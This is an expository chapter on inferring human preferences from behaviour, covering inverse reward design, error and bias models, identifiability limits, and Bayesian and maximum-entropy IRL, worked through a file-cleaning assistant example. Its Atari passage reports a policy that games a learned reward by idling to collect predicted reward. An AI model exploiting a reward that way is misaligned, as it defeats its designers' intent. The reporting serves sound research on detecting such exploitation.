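Programmers who write a reward function are also making a choice, so the system can treat the function as evidence of what they want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, and because her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, the robot may drive into it.

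Their remedy is to ask which true rewards would have made Alice's version a good choice in the places where she tested it. They call the reward she wrote a proxy and assume that

P(proxy | R) ∝ exp(β × expected value under R of what the proxy makes the robot do in testing)

A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour where there is no lava. The proxy therefore gives no evidence for one over the other, and the robot should stay unsure about lava even though Alice's function assigns it a definite number. In one of the paper's approximations, β acts as the number of times the robot pretends to have seen Alice follow the proxy, and the designers set it higher the more they trust her.

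The file-cleaning assistant needs a record of the programmer's tests as well as the scoring rule the programmer chose. Suppose the programmer can choose between three rules, which make the assistant delete, archive or leave a folder, and picks the one that makes it delete. If the programmer tried the rules on a folder of old installers, the choice gives no evidence about which kind of operator the assistant serves, because both kinds would value deleting, archiving and leaving that folder at 2, 1 and 0. The probability of "space" stays at 0.5. If the programmer tried them on a folder with the values in the worked example, the same choice raises that probability to 0.993.

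Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had lava on 5% of their squares. In the harder version, the robot received 50 noisy measurements of each square instead of a terrain label, and the proxy reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Robots that treated the proxy as evidence of what the designer wanted entered lava less often than robots that took it literally. All methods did worse when the robot first sorted squares into the three known terrains, because it could mistake lava for the target.

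Inference accounts for only part of this success. The robots also planned cautiously, judging each step by the worst of the plausible rewards. According to the paper, such a robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The experiment involved no human designers and used only rewards that were weighted sums. Its error model treats designers' errors as independent, but people who write reward functions probably share blind spots.

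Two later papers changed what designers have to provide. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the system combines these as observations of one true reward. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, the system asks the designer to choose between reward functions, and it selects the questions whose answers would be most informative. They report substantially better results in test environments than with inverse reward design.

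### When a deletion is a slip

The figure of 0.993 for one deletion depends on the assumption that a "records" operator deletes a folder only 0.5% of the time. But people also click the wrong button, and these misclicks happen regardless of what the folder contains.

Suppose 10% of the operator's choices are slips that land on one of the three options at random, and the other 90% follow the Boltzmann rule:

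- "space": 0.9 × 0.665 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.632
- "records": 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.038

With a 50/50 prior, one deletion now gives "space" a probability of 0.944. Deleting the next folder still has the highest expected value, but the chance of a "records" operator has risen from about 1 in 137 to 1 in 18. Even a slip rate of 1% lowers the probability of "space" from about 0.993 to 0.988.

Allowing for slips makes little difference when the evidence is weak. After the operator archives a folder, the probability of "records" is 0.731 with slips and 0.748 without. Slips matter most for choices that the Boltzmann rule treats as nearly impossible, which are also the high-stakes ones. If a "records" operator valued deletion at −40 instead of −4, one deletion would favour "space" by odds of roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1 under the plain rule. The more a deletion would harm a "records" operator, the surer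 the assistant would become, after one click, that it isn't serving one. With 10% slips, the probability of "space" after a deletion is 0.950 however bad the deletion would be.

Lowering β doesn't fix this. At β = 0.5, one deletion in the original example gives "space" a probability of only 0.912, but with a value of −40 the assistant is again almost certain. Designers need a separate term for errors that occur regardless of the stakes. They can expect such errors to average out, and after a second deletion the model with slips gives "space" a probability of 0.996.

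### False beliefs and temptation

More data doesn't correct an error that the person repeats. Suppose one "records" operator in five wrongly believes that the company backs up every folder, and so chooses exactly as a "space" operator would. One deletion raises the probability of "space" to 0.829, but further deletions cannot raise it above 0.833, because a "records" operator with the false belief would delete those folders too. An assistant that doesn't model this belief would become nearly certain of "space" on the same evidence. An assistant that does model it needs a different kind of evidence to get past 0.833, such as whether the operator has ever looked for a backup.

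Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built models that infer beliefs and biases along with preferences. The main bias they model is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and the delay in days, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 today. Thirty days earlier, the person prefers the $110, which is then worth $3.44, to the $100, which is worth $3.23. The person therefore plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when the day comes.

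Such people act differently depending on whether they foresee the temptation. In the paper's example, Alice, whom the paper calls naive, sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and gives in when she gets close to the shop. Beth has similar preferences but is "sophisticated": she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café. Someone using a model that allows only random errors would infer from Alice's trip that she likes donuts, and would struggle to explain Beth's detour.

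The program applies Bayes' rule to many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random error at once. From three trips in which a person went to the donut shop twice and the café once, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts. When Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, 54% (±7 points) chose the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement, but the result is also compatible with an even split. Their other experiments are more convincing. Most of the 120 people who had seen earlier trips to the café gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. But all the experiments used human judgement as the standard, so they show that the program's inferences are somewhat like an observer's, not that either is right about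 the person observed.

A file-cleaning operator might plan every evening to sort a folder the next day, then put it off again simply because they dislike sorting files. The assistant's original model treats each evening of neglect as a deliberate decision to leave the folder alone, so after five such evenings it would assign "records" a probability of 0.996.

### People with limited time and attention

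People make some errors because working out the best choice takes effort. A simple way to model this is with a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. In a grid, it goes to the nearest reward and misses a larger one further away. An observer who assumes full foresight would conclude that the planner doesn't value the larger reward.

The effort of checking a machine's suggestions causes a similar error. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a user who accepts or rejects proposed changes to a document, program or design. The probability of acceptance is

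σ(κ × (ΔV − ρ × g(d)))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, ΔV is the proposal's true benefit to the user, d is its distance from the present state, and g(d) is the effort of checking a proposal at that distance. The number ρ is the weight the user gives to this effort, and κ measures how decisively the user responds. If κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and g(d) = d², the user accepts a proposal with ΔV = 3 with probability 0.92 at a distance of 1, but only 0.18 at a distance of 3.

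An operator who rejects a plan to reorganise 4,000 files may want tidy folders but lack the time to check the plan. An assistant that ignores the effort of checking will interpret that rejection as dislike. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the user will probably reject the proposals from which the assistant would learn most about ρ. They tested their planner only on simulated users, and they based the distance penalty on evidence about status-quo bias, without fitting it to real responses.

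### People who are still finding out

All these models assume that the person already knows what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its example is somebody who tries several film genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers. The system observes only which films the person chooses, not how much they enjoy each one.

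The paper considers two models of how people might learn. In the first, the person is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The system can discover this person's favourite option by predicting whatever they chose last, but in general it can't learn anything else. Suppose the person chooses the same option every time. They would have no regret whether that option was the only good one or all the options were equally good, so no method can tell these cases apart. For example, if an operator has archived every folder for a year, the system can't tell whether deleting one would be a nuisance or a catastrophe.

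The second kind of learner makes Boltzmann choices based on a running estimate of the rewards, which converges on their true values. This learner still chooses worse options sometimes, so the system can recover the values of all the options, up to a constant, by taking the logarithm of how often each is chosen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on this method's total error, which grows more slowly than the number of observations if the learner learns fast enough and no option becomes too rare. They acknowledge that their Boltzmann learner is not a realistic picture of human limits, and their results are purely theoretical.

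The favourable result therefore depends on people making informative mistakes. Careful people reveal less, and an operator who has learned to be careful with files will reveal the least about the most important errors.

*Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example of the same effect with a biased person. Two rewards of different sizes lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, revealing which one it is. An observer benefits from this only if it knows the person is an optimist.

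### What a wrong human model costs

Researchers disagree about how much harm comes from getting these models slightly wrong. In a 2017 essay, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans argued that a system with the wrong model of human error can perform arbitrarily badly. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) illustrate this point in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* with a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

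Shah and colleagues then tested whether a system could learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. They simulated twelve people moving around a 14-by-14 grid. Six planned in different ways: optimally, with naive or sophisticated discounting, short-sightedly, overconfidently or underconfidently. The other six planned in the same ways but with Boltzmann noise. The system used a neural network to model the person's planning. To score the reward it inferred, the researchers calculated what share of the maximum true reward an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred one.

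| How the system modelled the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann | 79.7% |
| Learned, with the true reward known for 7,000 of 8,000 examples | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from the assumption that people plan well | about 86% |
| Learned, without that starting point | about 0% |

Learning the biases worked better than either standard assumption, but the best result required a large number of examples in which the person's preferences were already known. The last row reflects a problem in principle, because any behaviour is consistent with many combinations of biases and preferences.

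The neural network was also an imprecise planner, and this lowered scores more than the learning raised them. With an exact model of an optimal planner in its place, the system scored 98.1% on the optimal person, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. The paper's detailed results also show that, in these grids, ignoring a systematic bias lowered scores far less than ignoring random error. The exact model scored between 87.5% and 98.9% on the five people who were biased but not noisy, although it wrongly assumed that they planned optimally. It scored only 8.7% on the person whose only fault was Boltzmann noise.

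The task explains part of this. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased person who eventually reaches the best square shows where it is, and the system needs little more than that to score well. Real tasks often depend on how much worse one outcome is than another, and the file example shows why this is harder to learn. Suppose the assistant watches a "records" operator for years and infers the values from how often each action occurs, using the plain Boltzmann rule with β = 1, when in fact 10% of the operator's choices are slips.

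| True value of deleting | Inferred value of deleting | Inferred value of archiving (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −1.98 | 0.92 |
| −40 | −2.11 | 0.92 |

The value of leaving the folder alone is fixed at 0. The assumed probabilities are off by less than four percentage points in both rows, and the assistant still ranks the three actions correctly. But it understates the harm of deletion by half in the first row and by a factor of 19 in the second, and more observation won't correct this. With the other values unchanged, an assistant that accepts the value of −1.98 would delete a new operator's folder once the probability of "space" reached 0.75, when it should wait for 0.83.

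By contrast, a wrong β is often harmless. If the true β is 1 and the assistant assumes 2, it halves every inferred value, so the best action stays the same.

Theorems about errors in the human model support both the optimists and the pessimists. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), prove that small, adversarially chosen errors in the model can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions under which the reward error grows only in proportion to the model error. They consider this the more important result because it means that improving the human model improves the inferred reward. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), characterise exactly which model errors keep the reward error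 below a chosen threshold, and conclude that even very mild misspecification can cause very large reward errors.

A formula in the proofs by Abdel Sadek and colleagues helps show where the disagreement arises. It limits the error in the inferred values to 2/(κβ) times the error in the choice probabilities, where κ is now the probability of the rarest option. The limit is proportional, which is reassuring, but the multiplier grows without bound as that probability approaches zero. For a "records" operator who deletes 0.5% of folders, each percentage point of error in the probabilities allows an error of about 4 in the values, as large as the harm of deletion itself. Proportional limits are therefore useful when people choose every option fairly often, but they offer little protection against disastrous options, which sensible people almost never choose.

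## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Even with the right candidates and the right human model, watching the operator may never settle some questions. An objective is identifiable from a kind of evidence if unlimited evidence of that kind would single it out. For example, "space" and "records" operators value archiving and leaving alike, so even a million choices between those two options would leave the probabilities at 50/50. A shortage of data is a different problem, because more observation can fix it. If a "records" operator deletes one folder in 200, a week of watching shows little about how they value deletion, but enough years would reveal it.

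*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) treats a source of evidence as a function f that turns a reward function into data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. Researchers find out what a source cannot determine by working out which changes to the reward function leave the data the same.

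### Changes that leave behaviour the same

If somebody values every outcome equally, no action is better than any other, so whatever they do is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere therefore explains any behaviour. Ng and Russell's 2000 theorem shows why. As Amin and Singh (2016) restate it in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, behaviour π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

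(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states when the person follows their observed behaviour π, and P_a contains them for action a. The discount factor γ multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. The inequality means that the person never gains by taking a once and then returning to their usual behaviour. If the reward R is zero everywhere, the left side is always zero, so the inequality holds for any π in any environment.

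If the Boltzmann rule is right, an indifferent operator would delete, archive and leave folders equally often, so indifference can't explain why an operator archives 73% of them.

Adding the same number to every value also leaves the operator's choices unchanged under the rule, as does multiplying every value by 10 and dividing β by 10. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity superficial, like the difference between dollars and cents. It is superficial for a system that acts on a single reward, but a system that averages over several candidate rewards needs them all on one scale. A "space" operator with values of 20, 10 and 0 and a β of 0.1 chooses exactly like the original one with values of 2, 1 and 0 and a β of 1. But with the larger values, the expected value of deleting at the start is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−4) = 8, compared with 5.5 for archiving, so the assistant deletes the folder.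 The operator's choices can't show which scale is right, so designers have to set it.

When a task has several steps, reward can also move from one step to another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, recount a 1999 result by Ng and others about adding a "shaping potential". Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and let

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

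where action a leads from state s to state s′. Along any path the added terms cancel, except for the Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. The best behaviour therefore stays the same.

Suppose an operator deletes a folder by moving it to the bin, which earns a reward of 0, and then emptying the bin, which earns 2. A second reward function adds 2 when a folder enters the bin and subtracts 2 when it leaves, so moving the folder to the bin earns 2, emptying the bin earns 0, and restoring the folder earns −2. Without discounting, both functions give a total of 2 for a full deletion and 0 for moving a folder to the bin and then restoring it. They favour the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell from that behaviour whether the operator wants disk space or likes having folders in the bin.

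This matters if the assistant discounts differently from the operator. If it counts the second step at 40% of its value, deletion is worth 0.8 under the first reward and 2 under the second. Archiving is worth 1 under both, so the assistant archives under the first reward and deletes under the second.

We also cannot tell from choices how a person values each possible result of an action, because people choose before they know the result and so respond only to the average. Suppose somebody later needs one folder in ten. One "records" operator gains 2 from the space freed by deleting a folder but loses 60 if somebody needs it, which averages 2 + 0.1 × (−60) = −4. Another dislikes deleting and values it at −4 whatever happens. The two behave identically until the company introduces backups and nobody can lose a file. Deletion is then worth 2 to the first operator, who prefers it to anything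 else, but still −4 to the second.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this ambiguity rules out any guarantee for a changed environment. Even if the new environment differs only slightly in a single state, some reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly is as wrong as their measure allows. Such rewards can be extreme. For example, a value of 1,000,000 when nobody needs the folder and −9,000,040 when somebody does also averages −4. If the share of folders that people need fell from 10% to 9.9%, the average would jump to about 10,000. The theorem is less alarming for a system with a sensible prior, which would give such rewards almost no probability. But the protection then comes from the prior, because the extreme rewards fit the behaviour just as well.

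### The operator who wants the opposite

The Boltzmann rule depends on values only through their product with β, so changing the sign of β and of every value leaves every choice probability the same.

| | Delete | Archive | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary "records" operator, β = 1: value | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Perverse operator, β = −1: value | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Both: β × value | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both: probability of choice | 0.005 | 0.727 | 0.268 |

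The perverse operator wants the folder gone and usually picks the option they like least. Because each choice is equally likely from either operator, observing choices doesn't change the odds between them. If designers assign a 1% probability to the operator being perverse, it will still be 1% after ten years of observation. The predictive check that exposed the missing legal hold can't distinguish the two operators either, because both explanations predict the same choices.

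Suppose perversity has the same probability p for "space" and "records" operators. Every action's expected value is then multiplied by (1 − 2p). If p is 1%, the assistant acts as before. If p is 50%, every action has an expected value of zero, and above that the assistant starts by deleting the folder, which was previously the worst action. Designers avoid this by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they want. Hardly anyone would dispute this assumption about a person sorting files, but it comes from the designers, not the data.

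Sensible people's behaviour can also fit different preferences if the observer doesn't know what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, from her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confident play, that he has the better hand. These wishes are opposites in that hand, but each leads her to call when combined with the corresponding belief.

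### Separating wishes from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann generalise the problem by describing a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns R into the person's behaviour π, so p(R) = π, and it contains all the person's skill, bias and error. They assume the observer already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation would add nothing.

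The observer must now work back from π to p and R. For any reward whatever, some planner produces π, because a planner can ignore the reward and output π regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann also construct three degenerate explanations that fit any behaviour perfectly. For an operator who archives every folder, they are:

- The operator wants nothing and archives by reflex.
- The operator values archiving at 1 and everything else at 0, and always picks the best option.
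- The operator values archiving at −1 and everything else at 0, and always picks the worst option.

An assistant that accepted the reflex explanation could take any action. If it assumed that the operator always picks the best option, it would copy the operator, including the operator's mistakes. If it assumed that the operator always picks the worst option, it would do anything except archive.

When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward generates the policy π, so the program for a pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each degenerate pair needs only that program and a few more lines, such as "ignore the reward and do this" or "give 1 to whatever this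 would do". The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

This holds even if a person's real wishes and biases give the most compact program for generating their behaviour. The degenerate pair can use the same code, with all of it classed as reflex. The sign-flipped pair, with the opposite wishes and a planner that reverses them, needs only two extra minus signs. Penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't remove the problem.

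The proof applies to programming languages in which the extra lines are short, and it limits only how much longer the degenerate pairs can be. If those lines add 20 bits and each bit halves the prior, a preference for simplicity could still favour the real explanation by about a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the minimum. Such an explanation has to specify how strong each bias is, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to choose between conflicting ideas of rationality, which vary between cultures and within one person. The conjecture is plausible, but their argument doesn't prove it. The sign-flipped pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, because adding or removing two minus signs barely changes the length.

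In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use these to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano thinks this problem is still wide open.

The table would show that a "records" operator deletes one folder in 200. A purely predictive model will reproduce this, and an assistant that follows the model will delete one folder in 200 too. To do better than the operator, the assistant has to treat those deletions as mistakes, and greater predictive accuracy won't identify them as mistakes. The model of human error therefore determines which parts of a person's behaviour a machine should keep and which it should improve on. Christiano accepts that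 simple error models have worked in narrow domains where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that such models would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Watching people in different environments

Some of the ambiguity disappears when the observer sees the same person in more than one environment. An assistant that had watched "records" operators both with and without backups would know which of them disliked deletion itself. Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments. If the observer can set any rules for how actions lead from state to state, it can recover the reward, up to scale and a constant, from a small number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. If it must choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment each time works nearly as well as the best possible selection.

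Cao and colleagues show how much of a reward can't be recovered from behaviour in a single environment. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of n × k numbers. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) of them and leaves n free. In a filing system with 100 states and three actions, an observer would know 200 of the 300 numbers needed. They prove that a second environment, or a second discount factor, can fix everything except a constant, provided the environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the observer still can't recover the original reward if one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward.

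Comparing similar environments also gives unreliable estimates. Suppose the assistant estimates the loss from deleting a needed folder by comparing an office where people later need 10% of folders with one where they need none. If its estimate of the value of deletion is off by 0.1 in the first office, its estimate of the loss is off by 0.1/0.1 = 1. If people in the second office need 9% of folders instead, the same initial error puts the estimate of the loss off by 0.1/0.01 = 10.

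These results assume that the observer already knows how the person turns wishes into choices. Amin and Singh assume the person always acts optimally, while Cao and colleagues assume random errors of a known size. Observing more environments therefore doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because their π already covers the person's behaviour in every situation. An operator who perversely acts against their own wishes will do so in the second office too. Varied environments can still expose a wrong model of the person. Under Cao and colleagues' theorem, there may be no reward that fits the behaviour in both environments, in which case at least one assumption must be false.

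Even when the human and the machine work together, the machine still needs a variety of environments to learn from. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh point out that the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and others has a single environment, so the reward remains ambiguous even though the human can actively help the machine learn it.

### Assumptions about mistakes

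Armstrong and Mindermann propose building in normative assumptions, which say what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which wishes are likely. No observation can supply these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. They also note that people routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity.

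Modest assumptions can help a lot. When Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data, their system was useless until they had it start by assuming that people plan well. Stronger assumptions settle more but are more likely to be false. Skalse and Abate show that if people follow the Boltzmann rule with a known β, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the system acts in the environment where it learned. But they call it unrealistic to assume that people behave this way.

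Another source of evidence is the process that produces the choice. In the poker example, suppose one program calculates Alice's chances from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, while another estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below 50%. The first program's goal is to win money, and the second's is for Bob to win. They make the same choice, but anyone who can read the code can tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if labels in the code such as "chance of winning" mean what they appear to mean. With a human brain, somebody would first have to work out what its signals stand for.

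### Asking people what they want

An operator can also say, "I deleted that by mistake." In principle the argument still applies, because π includes everything a person would say, and a perverse operator might say the opposite of what they mean. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook their own biases. Interpreting speech therefore requires an assumption too, but "people usually mean what they say about their mistakes" is easier to defend than a complete theory of human error, and a designer who accepts it gains evidence that behaviour without speech doesn't provide.

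Asking people questions also provides information about options they almost never choose. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare possible courses of events without error, their answers reveal little more than an order. A records operator who ranks archiving a record above leaving it, and leaving it above deleting it, might value deletion at −4 or at −40. Answers with Boltzmann errors are again more informative. With unlimited comparisons between stretches of events of any length, they determine the reward of everything that can happen. However, this result depends heavily on the errors having exactly the Boltzmann form.

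Questions about gambles can measure the gap without relying on errors. The assistant could ask how much risk of deletion the operator would accept for a chance to have the folder archived instead of left alone. If deletion is worth −4, the operator should accept a risk of up to 20%, because 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 1 = 0. If it is worth −40, the limit is about 2.4%. But the calculation assumes that people weigh risks by expected value, and Skalse and Abate cite a long line of research showing that they often don't.

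### When the ambiguity matters

A system doesn't always need the exact reward. Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Let f(R) be the data a source produces under reward R, and g(R) the decision the system would make using R. The source is good enough when f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). For finding the best behaviour in an unchanged environment, most of the sources they study meet this condition. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because an order of preference doesn't determine which risks are worth taking.

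The file-cleaning assistant can therefore ignore whether the operator likes free space or full bins, provided that it discounts future rewards as the operator does. But if the company might introduce backups, the assistant needs to know whether the operator fears losing files or dislikes deletion itself. The same test shows that it can't ignore the degenerate explanations or the sign flip either, because they lead to different actions even when nothing changes.

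### Whether there is a true answer to find

Some alignment researchers reject the assumption, made so far, that a person's real preferences are a hidden fact that behaviour fails to reveal. They argue that a human is a physical system that has preferences only under some description that divides its behaviour into aims and errors. On this view, once designers have chosen the description, there are no further "true" preferences for the machine to check its answer against. Christiano thinks progress in cognitive science could solve the problem of identifying a person's real preferences, but would more likely show that the problem was not well defined.

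One objection to this view is that people seem to discover they were wrong about what they wanted, like the film-goer who turns out to enjoy thrillers. A defender can reply that the later opinion is just more behaviour, and that trusting it over the earlier one is again a choice of description. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't make every description equally good. Almost everyone would reject a description in which the operator hates everything they do.

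On either view, designers could look for actions that are good under every description the operator would accept. That may be enough to stop the assistant from deleting tax records. But designers still wouldn't know what the assistant should do for an operator who plans every evening to sort a folder and never does. The operator could accept a description in which they want the folder sorted but keep giving in to temptation, or one in which they would rather have a free evening.

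## Computing the inference, from small models to language models

The file-cleaning assistant can apply Bayes' rule exactly because it has only two candidate objectives and each of the operator's choices stands alone. Neither is true of larger problems. If a reward function assigns a number to each of a hundred states, the candidates fill a hundred-dimensional space, and no computer can sum over all of them as Bayes' rule requires. People's actions are also part of longer plans, so the system has to work out the plan before it can interpret the action. Algorithms for such problems have to approximate, and many save computation by keeping one best guess instead of a full set of probabilities.

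### Sampling reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use sampling to avoid computing the sum. Their program starts from a random reward function and repeatedly tries a small change to it. It scores the old and new versions by multiplying each one's prior probability by the probability of the observed behaviour under it. If the new version scores higher, the program adopts it. Otherwise, the program adopts it with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one. The sum would divide both scores, so it cancels out of this ratio. Over a long run, the share of time the program spends on each reward function approaches that function's posterior probability.

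With two candidates, the method is easy to follow by hand. After the operator archives one folder, "space" scores 0.1224 and "records" scores 0.3637. The program always moves from "space" to "records", and it moves back with probability 0.1224/0.3637, or 0.337. It therefore spends 74.8% of its time on "records", which matches the exact posterior of 0.748.

Scoring becomes expensive when an action is part of a plan. The Boltzmann rule then uses Q\*(s, a), the total reward a person can expect if they take action a in state s and act as well as possible afterwards:

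P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β × Q\*(s, a))

Suppose an operator moves a folder to the bin and can empty the bin later. Moving the folder is worth 0 in itself, and emptying the bin is worth 2 to a "space" operator and −4 to a "records" operator. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, Q\* for the move is 1.8 under "space", because that operator would go on to empty the bin. Under "records" it is 0, because that operator would leave the folder in the bin. To get these numbers, the assistant had to find the best plan under each candidate reward function. This is quick here, but in a video game it can take an entire training run for every reward function the sampler evaluates.

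Ramachandran and Amir reduce the computation by reusing the best plan from the previous step. After a small change to the reward, that plan is often still the best, and if it isn't, it usually needs only a few corrections. They prove that with a uniform prior and tightly bounded rewards, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's were. They also show that when the observed behaviour is optimal and completely known, Ng and Russell's method finds the most probable reward under one particular prior. The posterior typically has several peaks, so the most probable reward alone can be a poor summary of it.

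### Maximum-entropy methods

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, usually looks for one reward function. The learner calculates the demonstrator's average total for each feature, such as folders deleted or gigabytes freed. Many patterns of behaviour would give the same totals, so the learner chooses the most random one to avoid assuming anything else about the demonstrator. In an environment without chance events, the probability of each course of action is then proportional to the exponential of the weighted sum of its features, which is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole plans. The learner adjusts the weights until the predicted totals match the observed ones.

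For example, a "records" operator who handles 1,000 folders might delete 5, archive 727 and leave 268. With the value of leaving fixed at 0, the method gives archiving a value of ln(727/268) = 1.00 and deleting a value of ln(5/268) = −3.98, both close to the true values of 1 and −4. But if the operator had deleted three folders instead of five, the estimate for deleting would have been −4.49. In either case, the method returns a single number and doesn't indicate that it is based on so few deletions.

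In tasks with several steps, the learner has to plan again to recompute behaviour each time it changes the weights. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, observe that deep-learning versions can handle complex control problems but typically return only a single estimate.

### Ranked demonstrations

Brown and colleagues removed planning from the inference by changing the evidence. Somebody ranks whole demonstrations, and the program asks how well a candidate reward predicts the rankings:

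P(B preferred to A | R) = exp(β × R(B)) / (exp(β × R(A)) + exp(β × R(B)))

R(A) and R(B) are the sums of the rewards along each demonstration. The program can add them up without knowing what the best player would have done.

A neural network first learns to compress each game screen into 64 numbers, partly from the rankings and partly from tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting what happens next. The program then freezes the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum of those 64 numbers. It adds up each number over each demonstration once, so testing a new set of weights takes only a few multiplications. With 66 preference labels, a laptop generated 100,000 samples from the posterior in about five minutes. The older method needed more than ten hours on a powerful graphics processor to generate one sample.

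The method learned rewards for five Atari games from twelve mediocre demonstrations, and these rewards led to higher average scores than the best demonstration in every game. The posterior also helped expose a policy that exploited the learned reward. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, a policy that did nothing survived until the emulator timed out and collected a small predicted reward at every step. Its true score was zero, but its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained policies that played the game. However, the 5th percentile of the idle policy's predicted return across the sampled rewards was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best of the four.

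The lower bound was less reliable in Breakout. A policy with a true score of 401 had a bound of −370, while one that never released the ball had a bound of 1.0. The good policy hit bricks that no demonstration had reached, so there was no evidence that hitting them was desirable. When Brown and colleagues added one ranked example of each policy, the bounds changed to 289 and −13.5.

The drawback of this speed is that the samples differ only in their 64 weights. If the frozen network has dropped some detail of the screen, no sampled reward can depend on it, and the posterior can't reflect uncertainty about how it affects the reward. In small grid problems where the demonstrators played optimally, the older method also did significantly better once it had more than five demonstrations.

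### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry fit

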